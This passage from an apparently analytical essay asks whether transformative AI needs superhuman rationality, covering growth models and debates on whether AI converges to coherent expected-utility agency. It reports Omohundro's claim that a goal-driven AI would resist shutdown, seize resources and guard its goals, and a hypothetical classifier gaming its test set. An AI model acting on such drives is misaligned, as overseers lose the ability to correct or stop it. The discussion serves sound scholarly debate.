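Most of these effects didn't last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the experiments didn't test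 this. They also involved strangers exchanging text, so a friend, or a politician speaking in person, might do better against AI.

The experiments show that trained people fall well short of the limit of persuasion in a short text conversation. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about persuading people to act against their own interests. In the same essay, the two had already discounted an earlier study in which participants gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. The critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, cites several suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Even if the chatbots contributed to these deaths, the cases don't show whether AI is better at such persuasion than a skilled human manipulator. A direct comparison would require persuading people to do themselves real harm, which no ethics committee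 should approve.

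## How systems of ordinary rationality could transform the economy

People of ordinary rationality made the Industrial Revolution, so a change of that size can't require better reasoning than theirs. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work such an engine could do. In the railway mania of the 1840s, British investors lost fortunes on unprofitable lines, but the country still got thousands of miles of track. Engineers copied the designs that worked and dropped those that failed, which over many years made up for much bad judgement.

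The usual reply is that all this took generations. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, steam engines in the mid-nineteenth century added 0.2% a year to productivity growth for twenty years, then 0.38% a year for another twenty. That comes to about 12% over four decades. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the American economy's main source of mechanical power until 1920.

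The definition of transformative AI sets no time limit, so this history refutes the claim that such AI requires superhuman rationality. It does not refute the narrower claim that a change of this size within a decade or so would require it. Whether that is true depends on what slowed the earlier revolutions. If people took too long to have good ideas, better reasoning might be the only remedy. If there were too few skilled workers, or machines cost too much, AI systems could remove the obstacle without thinking better than people do.

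### Copies, speed and cost

Suppose a program does an accountant's job as well as an average accountant. The accountant works 40 of the 168 hours in a week and the program can work all of them, so it does 4.2 times as much. If it is also ten times as fast, it does 42 times as much. A thousand copies would then do the work of 42,000 accountants, though no copy would understand accounts any better than the people it replaced. The copies would increase effective labour, which is the amount of work available, counting the number of workers, their speed and their hours. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, similarly estimates that an automated AI researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

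Copying also removes the need to train each worker separately. Each human accountant takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, whereas a developer trains a model once and every copy starts with everything it learned. If one copy works out how to apply a new tax rule, the developer can pass the method to all the others. But copies also share mistakes. If the model misreads the rule, a thousand copies will misread it in the same way, while some of a thousand human accountants would probably have read it correctly and pointed out the error.

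A cheap enough worker doesn't even have to be as good as a person. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, sets out the condition for a laboratory to use a machine for a task. Let m be the machine's output per hour and μ its hourly cost, and let H and w be the same quantities for a person. The machine's cost advantage is

c = (m × w) / (H × μ)

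and it is worth using when c is at least 1. A system that works at half the speed of a $40-an-hour person but costs $2 an hour has an advantage of (0.5 × 40) / (1 × 2) = 10. This assumes that the finished work is equally good. A cheap system that misreads X-rays would be a poor bargain at any price.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could greatly exceed people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The thousand accountants have some of the advantages of speed and collective size, but none in quality.

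The claim that transformative AI requires superhuman rationality is more informative if it means that individual decisions must be better than people's. Someone could defend the claim by also counting speed and numbers as rationality, since fast thinkers decide better by a given deadline and large organisations may weigh evidence better than any of their members. But any workforce productive enough to transform the economy might then qualify as superhumanly rational, and we would learn very little from the claim.

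### Workers that an economy can build

Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated human brains, a useful test because the workers make decisions as humans do, with human habits and biases. Employers mostly copy a small number of unusually productive people, probably fewer than a thousand, and many of the copies run at about a thousand times human speed. Competition drives their wages down towards the cost of the hardware they run on.

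A standard formula from economics gives a sense of what so much extra labour could do. Let Y be output, K capital (machines, buildings and vehicles) and L effective labour:

Y = K^0.3 × L^0.7

If effective labour grows tenfold while capital stays the same, output rises to 10^0.7 (about five) times its old level. It rises less than tenfold because ten workers now share the equipment that one used to have. Once capital has also grown tenfold, output is ten times its old level.

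Building that capital takes time. Suppose the economy invests a fifth of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear every year, and had a steady stock of capital before the change. Output then reaches about seven times its old level after ten years and eight times after twenty. Most of the gain comes as soon as the labour arrives. This calculation assumes that AI systems can do every kind of work that people do.

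Hanson's economy grows faster still because it can manufacture workers. In an ordinary economy, doubling the capital while the population stays the same raises output by only 23%. If investors can buy workers as well as machines, doubling both doubles output, and the economy can reinvest the proceeds to double them again. Suppose a computer that runs one AI worker costs $10,000, and the worker earns $20,000 a year after paying for electricity. After six months, the worker has earned enough to buy a second computer, and six months later the two workers have earned enough to buy two more.

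This growth can last only while AI workers' earnings stay high and manufacturers can supply enough computers. As AI workers multiply, each one earns less unless offices, vehicles and power stations multiply too, and a chip factory takes years to build. But the calculation does not depend on AI workers reasoning better than people.

### Ordinary jobs or research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect most of AI's value to come from systems that do ordinary jobs, as they argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Many predictions of rapid change emphasize research instead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes of a "country of geniuses in a data center", which suggests that the quality of the thinking matters most.

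Erdil and Barnett start with American output per hour, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Around half of this growth came from capital deepening, an increase in the equipment available to each worker. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that additional labour and capital don't explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 of those points to privately funded research and development, and Erdil and Barnett add about as much again for public research. Research therefore accounts for about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly 20%. Much of the remainder came from better management, practice, and firms adopting techniques that others already used.

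Erdil and Barnett also point out that in the American economy, 10% more labour raises output by about 6%, while 10% more research raises it by perhaps a fifth as much. Employers spend about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They conclude that automating work in general could eventually make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does now, which they call a "general automation explosion".

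Their other argument is that research jobs are harder to automate than they look. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six. The most important task on the list is following safety procedures when handling toxic materials. A system that could do the whole job would have to manage long projects, work with colleagues and handle equipment, and a system with those abilities could do most other jobs too. On this view, AI would automate ordinary work in several waves before it transformed science.

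Critics of the essay reply that some research will be automated early. AI researchers are paid so much that even an expensive AI worker could be worth using in their place. Research also tolerates failure better than surgery does, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. AI companies know the work well, have records of how their own staff do it, and need no licence to automate it. A government competing with a rival may also care more about weapons and chips than about the size of the economy.

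The 20% figure may also understate research's contribution. Growth accounting credits a new machine to capital even when a firm bought it because research had made it better than the old one. Without new designs, firms would soon have run out of profitable things to buy. If research deserves a share of the credit for capital deepening too, it would account for closer to half of productivity growth, the share that Erdil and Barnett find for total factor productivity alone. That is still compatible with their advice to look at ordinary jobs, but it makes research a much more serious rival as a source of growth.

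This disagreement is mostly about which jobs AI takes over first. Whichever side is right, the claim that transformative AI requires superhuman rationality is weak, because research can also speed up when there are more researchers with ordinary judgement. Ordinary people have the abilities that Erdil and Barnett say are missing, such as handling equipment and keeping a long project on course.

### Many tools or one mind

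Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a similar question in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a small team might build an AI system that improved its own design until it outstripped the rest of the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He argued that a civilisation's abilities lie mostly in an enormous stock of tools, skills and facts that millions of people have built up and exchange with one another. A newcomer with a clever design would still lack nearly all of it and would have to trade for it.

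In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart's laboratory developed the computer mouse and early forms of hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart planned to build tools that would make his team better at building tools. The inventions were excellent and eventually spread widely, but the team didn't gain a growing lead over the rest of the industry. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding quotes Ramez Naam's similar example of Intel, which uses its own chips to design faster ones. Intel has had this feedback loop for decades, yet like most large companies it grew more slowly in percentage terms as it got larger.

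Yudkowsky replied to examples of this kind that the human brain stayed the same throughout. Intel's engineers got better computers but didn't get better at thinking, so the example can't show what would happen if the designer improved along with the tools. He also pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same basic design as ours but are about a third of the size, and who have built no industry. Hanson attributed much of that difference to culture, because humans can copy and accumulate one another's discoveries.

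The examples of Engelbart and Intel therefore don't rule out Yudkowsky's scenario, but they support the view that ordinary minds can achieve a great deal through accumulated tools. That is enough to reject the claim that transformative AI requires superhuman rationality. Hanson thinks machine workers could shorten the time the world economy takes to double to months or even weeks. He estimates that it doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen years under industry, although human brains hardly changed in between.

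Vinding is more doubtful. He argues that hardware and energy would soon become the bottleneck even with a million times as many agents writing software, and that the task would then be to expand the whole economy.

### The limit set by remaining human work

As with Yudkowsky and Soares's shopping trip, the part of a job that doesn't speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. If a tenth of the work stays at human speed, a project can go at most ten times as fast. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) applies the same idea to the whole economy. It calls the slow tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. A standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because rubber seals failed, although its other parts worked.

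In their model, output depends on many tasks, and σ (the elasticity of substitution) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They take σ to be less than 1, which makes every task essential. The case of σ = ½ is the easiest to follow. With only two tasks, which produce amounts Y₁ and Y₂, total output Y is given by

1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂

where a₁ and a₂ are weights that add up to 1. Suppose both tasks start at 1, so that Y is also 1, and let a₂ be 0.1. If AI makes Y₁ infinite, the first term disappears but the second remains. Then 1/Y = 0.1, and output has risen tenfold. The general formula, where s is the share of the economy's costs that goes to the automated tasks, is

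gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

It gives these multiples of the original output when the automated tasks become infinitely productive:

| Share automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, unlimited free software would make Americans only about 1% richer, and automating half of all paid work would raise output by less than a fifth. The bottom row shows that the tenfold limit depends on how easily tasks can be substituted for one another. With the same tenth of the work remaining, the possible gain is less than threefold if substitution is very hard and a thousandfold if it is fairly easy.

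These estimates are also low in one respect, because the formula assumes the remaining tasks keep the same people and equipment. If everyone whose job was automated could move to the remaining work and do it equally well, the exponent would become 1 / (1 − σ). At a σ of 0.3, the gain from automating a third of the economy would then be 78% instead of 19%. Few lawyers could retrain as electricians in a month, so the true gain is probably between the two, and closer to 78% if people have several years to adjust.

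To predict growth over time, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. They estimate the pace of automation since 1950 and extend the pattern. In the January 2026 version, projected output per person is only 4% above its previous trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. They called those numbers very preliminary, and the March version lowers the 2060 figure to 13%.

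The forecast is sensitive to its assumptions. In the January version, a single 25% improvement in research productivity raised the gain after twenty years from 4% to 22%. The March version adds a scenario in which machines improve throughout the economy as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model stops being usable at that point. Charles Jones's slides from May 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show growth reaching 13% in this scenario, a rate that doubles an economy in less than six years.

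The historical data are also weaker than the precise figures suggest. No official statistics record which tasks machines took over in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT, and they call the result a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines in the private business sector have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

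Jones also has a simpler historical argument, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. Growth didn't speed up even though a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Perhaps each of these inventions only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same.

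This does little to support the claim that transformative AI requires superhuman rationality. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. A superhumanly rational system in a data centre couldn't rewire the building either. It might design a robot that could, but a large number of ordinary engineers might also do that.

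The exception would be an economy whose weakest link was judgement. The abstract of Jones's paper gives the example of computers that perform mathematical operations very quickly while people must still decide which operation to perform and which hypothesis to test. If AI systems never learned to make such choices, people would have to make them, at human speed. But a system that chose only as well as a competent scientist would remove this bottleneck.

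Benjamin Jones's model of research makes it possible to compare breadth with brilliance. Take a research budget, and suppose that tasks substitute for one another as they do when σ is ½. An AI system performs a fraction γ of the tasks, and C is its average cost advantage over people at those tasks. Compared with research by people alone, the same budget produces progress faster by a factor of

1 / (γ/√C + 1 − γ)²

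Under these assumptions, moderate ability at nearly all research tasks speeds up research as much as extreme ability at half of them. A system that handles half of the tasks at a hundredth of the human cost speeds up research by a factor of 3.3, and so does one that handles 90% of the tasks at a quarter of the human cost. If the first system became infinitely good at its half of the tasks, the factor would rise only to 4.

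### What separates the forecasts

The largest disagreement is about when machines will be able to do the remaining work, especially physical work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that general-purpose robots will match typical human workers around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario implies that robots won't match workers until the 2040s or later, and Bayesian Investor thinks this difference in dates explains nearly all of the difference in growth. Once human labor no longer limits growth, the difficulty of substituting one task for another matters much less, and energy and other physical constraints would determine how fast the economy grows.

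Bayesian Investor points out that AI systems complete longer and longer tasks on computers, and claims that the pattern extends to physical work. That claim is the weakest part of the argument, because software can practise on a computer millions of times cheaply, while a robot can break things when it makes mistakes. The early date also requires factories to produce robots in very large numbers soon after the first good one appears. Jones and Tonetti, in contrast, base their slower scenario on decades in which nobody had a general-purpose learning machine, so it could easily miss a real change.

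Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, identifies other assumptions in the economists' model that favour slow growth. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks in proportions fixed in advance, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, because whoever automates the last expensive step stands to earn the most. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI systems that improve AI. It has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, although slow-growing human labour is the main limit on growth in its results. Coey admits that listing changes to the model is far easier than building one that includes them.

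Some economists have built models in which bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a 2026 model in which growth can accelerate without limit if automation spreads from task to task fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once the last weak links disappear. Both camps accept that automating everything would bring explosive growth but differ on how soon that could happen and how much the economy would gain on the way.

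They also use the word "slow" differently. In his slides, Jones predicts that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and adds that changes can be enormous even if they take 30 years instead of five. He could count as an optimist under a definition of transformative AI that sets no deadline.

### Steady progress and sudden change

Experience so far fits the weak-link account. In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (Noahpinion, July 2026), Noah Smith points out that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old mathematical problem, while most people still lived and worked much as before. Productivity growth was decent but unremarkable, and slightly more Americans worked as long-distance lorry drivers than a decade earlier. Mathematics makes up a tiny share of the economy, so even unlimited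 mathematical ability would add little to output directly. Its effects on other industries would take longer to appear, and a few months of data can't rule them out.

Smith wrote about the subject again on Noahpinion in late 2026, after a public argument about whether AI was about to cause an intelligence explosion. He suggests that this argument may matter less than people think. If progress continues at its present steady rate, he expects AI to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, and he thinks robotics will probably follow. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and nobody calls that an explosion. Steady progress might therefore be enough to transform the world.

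Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would produce smooth growth in the economy. A technology usually has little effect until it becomes useful enough to be worth buying. Firms then adopt it quickly, and productivity in their industry rises sharply over a short period. He cites studies that found this pattern with electrification and computer-controlled machinery, and he calls these jumps "little local Singularities".

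Suppose a self-driving lorry costs $60 an hour to run, a lorry with a driver costs $30, and the cost of the self-driving one falls by 10% every year. After six years it still costs about $32, and hardly anybody has bought one. In the seventh year it falls below $29, and every haulage company has a reason to switch. Someone who only counted self-driving lorries on the road would see almost no change for six years and then a sudden surge, even though the technology had improved at the same rate throughout.

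How suddenly the whole economy changes depends on timing. If lorries reach the threshold in 2029, warehouses in 2034 and building sites in 2041, each industry has its own upheaval while total growth rises only moderately. If one general-purpose robot lets all three reach it in the same year, the change is sudden everywhere. Smith's forecast includes superhuman systems, so it can't show that ordinary ones would be enough in every industry. But a haulage company would switch to a vehicle that drove as safely as a good human driver and cost less, and it would have no reason to wait for one that drove better.

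## Whether advanced AI systems would become fully rational agents

Self-driving lorries can transform haulage without making better decisions than a good human driver. But some theorists think a sufficiently capable, more general AI system would find and remove the inconsistencies in its own decisions, however it was designed, until it came close to the ideal agent of expected utility theory. If they are right, AI workers with ordinary human rationality would be temporary, and forecasters would have good reason to model future AI as an agent that improves itself as efficiently as it can.

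### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented the best-known version in talks and papers in 2007 and 2008. It uses the idea of a vulnerability, which *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) defines as anything that uses up an agent's resources without getting it anything it values. His argument has five premises.

1. An intelligent system has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
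2. Once the system is powerful enough, those actions include changing its own software and hardware. A change that makes it more efficient pays off for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to look for such changes.
3. Inconsistent preferences and beliefs are vulnerabilities. They expose an agent to money pumps and Dutch books, and circular preferences can waste its time and energy even if nobody exploits them.
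4. A system that examines itself will find its vulnerabilities and remove them, unless removing them costs too much.
5. An agent with no vulnerabilities behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.

Omohundro concludes that self-improving systems of every design, from neural networks to theorem provers, will converge on the same kind of rational agent.

Premise 4 distinguishes these systems from animals. Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. If its species had evolved among car bumpers, natural selection would have removed the habit. But evolution corrects only the mistakes that have actually reduced the number of offspring animals have. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) adds that markets work the same way, since competitors can punish only the irrational behaviour they have discovered.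 A self-improving system could look for its own weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced systems will have unless designers deliberately counteract them. He argues that a robot that values only winning chess games would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off, and that it would also try to acquire more computers and protect its goals from alteration.

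The argument has two limits even if every premise is true. Premise 1 applies only to a system that already pursues a goal and judges its own design by that goal. Under premise 4, an agent can keep any inconsistency that is expensive to fix. If a circular preference costs a system ten dollars a year and removing it would take a million dollars of retraining, a rational system will leave it alone. Real systems might therefore approach Omohundro's ideal agent slowly and never reach it.

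### What the coherence theorems prove

Premise 5 is a coherence argument. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley reconstructs the general form of these arguments as follows. Certain theorems supposedly show that an agent will be liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. (A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about, and better in no way.) Advanced AI systems won't choose dominated strategies, so it will be possible to represent them as maximising expected utility.

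Thornley objects that no theorem shows this. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's concerns exploitation or loss. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem, which concerns dominated policies, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone, but Thornley finds that the derivation leaves out completeness and continuity, two of the four axioms.

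Completeness matters most. Thornley imagines an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But it might still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences.

A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering the album for the egg and a dollar, then offering the egg alone for the album. An agent that accepted both trades would have the egg back but would have lost the dollar. However, its preferences don't require it to accept the second trade. It could follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone, and by its own standards it would be no worse off for refusing. Thornley shows that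 an agent that follows this rule is immune to every money pump directed at incomplete preferences. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, the rule never requires it to act against those preferences.

In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money-pump arguments for all four axioms. Thornley replies that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms rely on completeness, so they also fail if an agent can safely have gaps in its preferences.

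One commenter replied to Thornley's post with a short proof that an agent's preferences can't be cyclic if it has a price for switching between any two situations and no sequence of switches can make it pay to end up where it started. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cyclic preferences, and that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. The commenter agreed that coherence theorems alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, and that the argument also needs a reason to expect AI systems to have goals.

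John Wentworth and David Lorell offer a more serious reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can often do better by committing in advance to certain choices. Suppose an agent cares about two things that it can't compare, and accepts a change only if neither gets worse. Half the changes it is offered add 10 to the first and take 1 from the second, and the other half do the reverse. The agent refuses them all and gains nothing. If it committed to accepting them all, it would gain an average of 4.5 per offer on each thing. An agent that made enough of these commitments would begin to act as though its preferences were complete.

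This reply works only if the agent knows roughly which offers to expect and can bind itself. Even then, it only gives the agent a reason to close some gaps, which is a weaker conclusion than premise 5. The case against circular preferences is much stronger. A self-modifying system would probably remove circular preferences if they caused it noticeable losses, but it might keep many gaps indefinitely, and some of those could affect self-improvement. For example, a system with a gap between finishing its work as it is and finishing it after an upgrade would not give up even a small amount to get the upgrade.

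### Whether consistency implies goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questions what one would learn from finding that an AI system maximises expected utility. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a system much cleverer than people will look consistent to them, because it could notice any mistake that they could. But he shows that every possible pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the system's next action, and define

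U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

The system gets the maximum score of 1 at every step. By this definition, a robot that only twitches its arm maximises utility perfectly, even though it doesn't collect spare parts or try to stop anyone from switching it off. The formal result therefore can't establish whether an advanced system will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, let alone try to improve itself.

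This doesn't contradict Thornley's claim that an agent with preferential gaps doesn't maximise any utility function, because the two assign utilities to different things. Thornley considers utilities for particular outcomes, such as having the egg or the album. Shah allows utilities to depend on the whole history of events, including the system's own actions, and some utility function of that kind fits any behaviour.

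Defenders of the coherence argument reply that Shah's strange utility functions would not survive training. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system makes many attempts at a task and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. If scores depend on results, a system that wastes time twitching or trading in circles will score poorly. This is a good reason to expect systems that steer towards results, but it rests on how developers train AI and depends little on the theorems. Shah argues only that intelligence by itself doesn't imply goals, and he treats whether people will choose to build systems with goals as a separate question.

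Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, takes a position between the two sides, arguing in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that pressure towards consistency makes goal-directed behaviour more likely but rules nothing out. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the example of a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it became more consistent, it would be more likely to settle on a price of exactly twelve than to start wanting one peculiar sequence of purchases. A system that starts with something like goals would therefore probably end up with similar goals and fewer conflicts between them. The twitching robot has no such conflicts, so pressure towards consistency would not push it to change.

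### Selection and choice

In 2019, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger gave the name "convergent rationality" to the idea that AI systems become more rational as they become more intelligent. In *Let's Talk About "Convergent Rationality"*, he asks whether this would happen to a program that classifies data. Suppose it labels a set of photographs, some so blurred that even the best possible program would get only 95% of the set right. A program whose goal was a high score could do better by replacing the test photographs with easy ones. In Krueger's experience, ordinary classifiers don't seem to pursue such strategies even when they have the opportunity. He suspects that a system must already be fairly rational before it will try to become more so, and that self-improvement might never take it past certain limits.

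His discussion helps separate two claims that people often make together. The first is that training selects for rational agents, because inconsistent systems score badly and training adjusts them. The second is that agents choose to become rational, because they notice their own inconsistencies and correct them. Omohundro's premise 4 is about choice, while the reply to Shah about reinforcement learning is about selection.

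Selection removes only the mistakes that lower scores in training, a weakness like the one in Omohundro's bird example. It may also be too weak to remove rare mistakes. If a circular preference lowers a system's score by 1% on one task in a thousand, the average loss is 0.001%, which random variation would easily hide. This may be why a model such as Qwen3-4B could learn to reason and still price a mug inconsistently. Its developers had much more reason to train it on mathematics than on buying and selling mugs. As developers train systems on longer and more varied work, selection will act against more kinds of mistakes.

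A system that chose rationality could also correct mistakes that never came up in training. But it would need to have goals, recognise that some habit was getting in the way of them, and change the habit without breaking anything else. The last requirement is difficult for a neural network, whose preferences are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Omohundro, by contrast, pictured a system that stored its utility function separately from its beliefs and could inspect and protect it.

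Even a system that met all these requirements might not become consistent. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that most such repairs would help, but says she doesn't know.

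Selection and choice lead to different forecasts. If systems become more rational mainly through selection, they will do so at the pace of training, mostly in the areas their developers reward, and researchers can watch it happen. If they do so mainly through choice, their rationality might increase suddenly once they could redesign themselves. Selection could eventually produce a system capable of choosing to redesign itself, so gradual change so far doesn't rule out a sudden change later.

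### Weaker kinds of goal-directedness

Grace also doubts that firms will pay for fully rational agents. She uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without consistently maximising a utility function. No real agent can maximise perfectly, so all of them are pseudo-agents to some degree. A thermostat is near one end of the spectrum. A system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, funding research and building a mining empire is near the other. People are somewhere in between.

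Many useful systems could remain what Grace calls weak pseudo-agents, which behave even less like maximisers than people do. Her example is a household robot that runs on a huge number of "if this, then that" rules. It could tidy a house reliably without searching for new ways to do it, and since none of its rules concerns improving itself, nothing would push it to become more consistent. Similarly, an AI system might plan strategy for Walmart, and even forecast competitors' moves, because it had learned to behave like a good strategist, without necessarily pursuing Walmart's profits by every effective means.

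Firms do gain something from goal-directed systems, which can work out how to reach an objective without the firm employing somebody to break the work into steps. But the harder a system pursues a badly specified objective, the more damage it may do. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

Suppose a cautious system earns its owner $100 and does $10 of damage, while a more single-minded one earns $150 and does $80 of damage. If the owner has to pay for all the damage, the cautious system nets $90 and the single-minded one $70. If the owner has to pay for only $30 of the single-minded system's damage, that system nets $120. Grace accepts that firms will therefore build more agency into their systems than is good for society, but she sees no reason to expect them to build full maximisers.

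Critics reply that a system can be powerful without resembling an ideal maximiser, as long as it can reliably achieve difficult objectives in unfamiliar circumstances. Firms want that ability because their hardest problems are unfamiliar; a robot that runs on fixed rules can't invent a new battery, for example. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern made the related argument that systems that act for themselves will outcompete those that only give advice, partly because they don't have to wait for a person and partly because they can choose which data and experiments to learn from.

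Gwern's argument is persuasive for work such as research, where the route to the goal is unknown. Firms doing such work have a reason to build systems that search widely for solutions to a given problem. But these systems won't necessarily have goals that extend beyond that problem. Grace points out that a chess player who cares only about winning her current timed game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to play better chess. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to finish a design by Friday has no reason to start a self-improvement project that would take months.

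### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler proposed an alternative to the self-improving agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service, for example, translates a text and then stops. It may do this far better than any human translator without having any plans for the future.

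AI research also consists of tasks. One service might propose designs for a new model, another prepare the training data, a third run the training and a fourth test the result. People would decide which of the resulting systems to release, and the better ones would help with the next round of research. Drexler describes this as recursive improvement of technology, rather than an agent improving itself. Because the services include developing new services, he thinks that together they could eventually do everything people expect of a superintelligence.

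If Drexler is right, an intelligence explosion could therefore happen without a unified agent or systems that are rational in Omohundro's sense. It would only require systems that are good at research tasks. The services also wouldn't combine into a unified rational agent by accident. Drexler notes that there is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents into one, and that in game theory rational agents often reach results that are bad for all of them.

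Evidence since 2019 for this view is mixed. Developers have trained general models that can write code, read papers and plan experiments, rather than the separate specialised system for each task that Drexler's readers might have expected. But many copies of one general model often work on separate assignments and stop when they finish, much as his services would. These assignments are also getting longer and less closely supervised, which makes the systems more like agents. Drexler doesn't deny that people can build agents, but he argues that they don't need them to get the benefits of advanced AI.

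The main difference for forecasts is who decides to improve the system. An agent of Omohundro's kind would seek to improve itself without instructions, and he expects it to treat any barrier as a problem to solve. Services improve because people and firms pay for the work, so progress would slow if investors lost interest or a government restricted it. If firms competed fiercely, they might still work about as hard to improve services as an agent would to improve itself.

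Human decisions could also delay the services. Suppose each round of improvement takes 30 days of automated work, followed by 10 days in which managers study the results and choose the next project. If the services become ten times as fast, a round takes 13 days instead of 40. An agent that worked at the same speed but made the choices itself in one day would finish a round in four days. Firms could close most of this gap by automating the managers' choices too, and would have a strong incentive to, but they would then be relying on the AI's judgement.

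A fully rational agent might also waste less. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", an efficient system shifts resources between its parts until the last unit spent on each brings the same benefit. If another million dollars of chips would speed up research by 3%, and another million dollars of data by 1%, the agent would move money from data to chips until an extra million brought the same speedup from either. A firm that uses AI services might keep spending the money on data because the head of the data team is persuasive. Forecasters who assume perfect allocation will then overestimate the speed of progress, though competition should limit the error.

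### Whether a rational AI would build its successor

Omohundro expected rational agents to try to improve themselves and to protect their goals, but these aims can conflict. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, discusses this conflict in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. People worry about building an AI system more capable than themselves because they don't know how to make sure that it shares their goals. An AI system that considered building a more capable successor would have the same worry. A rational system might refuse to build the successor if it couldn't make sure that the successor shared its goals.

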